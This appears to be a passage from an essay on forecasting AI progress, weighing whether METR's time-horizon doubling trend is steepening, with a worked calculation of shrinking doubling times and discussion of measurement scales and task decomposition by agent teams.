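METR's record looks more like Davidson's picture so far. The doubling time has shortened from about 210 days to 185, 135 and 110, so a steep trend has become steeper. Greenblatt had also taken seriously the possibility of a jump in 2025. He thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by that August if companies scaled up reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. Companies did both, but the horizon reached only a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

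Claude Opus 4.6 is the best candidate in the table for a jump above the trend. The trend starts at five hours in November 2025 and doubles every 131 days, which gives about 7.5 hours at the model's release date. METR measured 12 hours, but 7.5 is well inside the 95% interval, so the result doesn't establish a break from the trend. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose far more suddenly in 2026, though on puzzles chosen to be hard for AI.

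A trend that keeps steepening can be hard to distinguish from one that changed speed once. Reinforcement learning may have moved the horizon onto a faster exponential path, which it will follow until companies can no longer expand that kind of training quickly. In that case the doubling time should stay near 3.6 months or lengthen. If AI research by AI is the main cause, each doubling should take less time than the one before. Suppose each takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings, starting at 3.6 months, is then

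3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

With a constant doubling time, the same three years would bring ten doublings and a horizon of about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years. The infinite result should not be taken literally, but the two paths differ by only a few weeks on when the next doubling or two would happen, which is less than METR can measure. METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the speed-up.

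Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that even the word "steep" assumes a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of ability, as a degree does for temperature. No AI test provides such a scale, so researchers can't establish that one improvement is larger than another. Fithian's result is an example of this problem. A break that appears in only one measure may therefore come from the scale. It would be more convincing if it appeared in several unrelated measures at once, with the same tasks before and after, and went far beyond published forecasts. Companies would also have to disclose the compute used for each model.

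A smooth rise in the horizon could still have an abrupt effect. Cotra points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job, but they routinely split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage such a project while others did the pieces, and teams of agents could take on software projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Researchers could test this by giving each new generation of models the same few very large projects and recording how much of each they finish.
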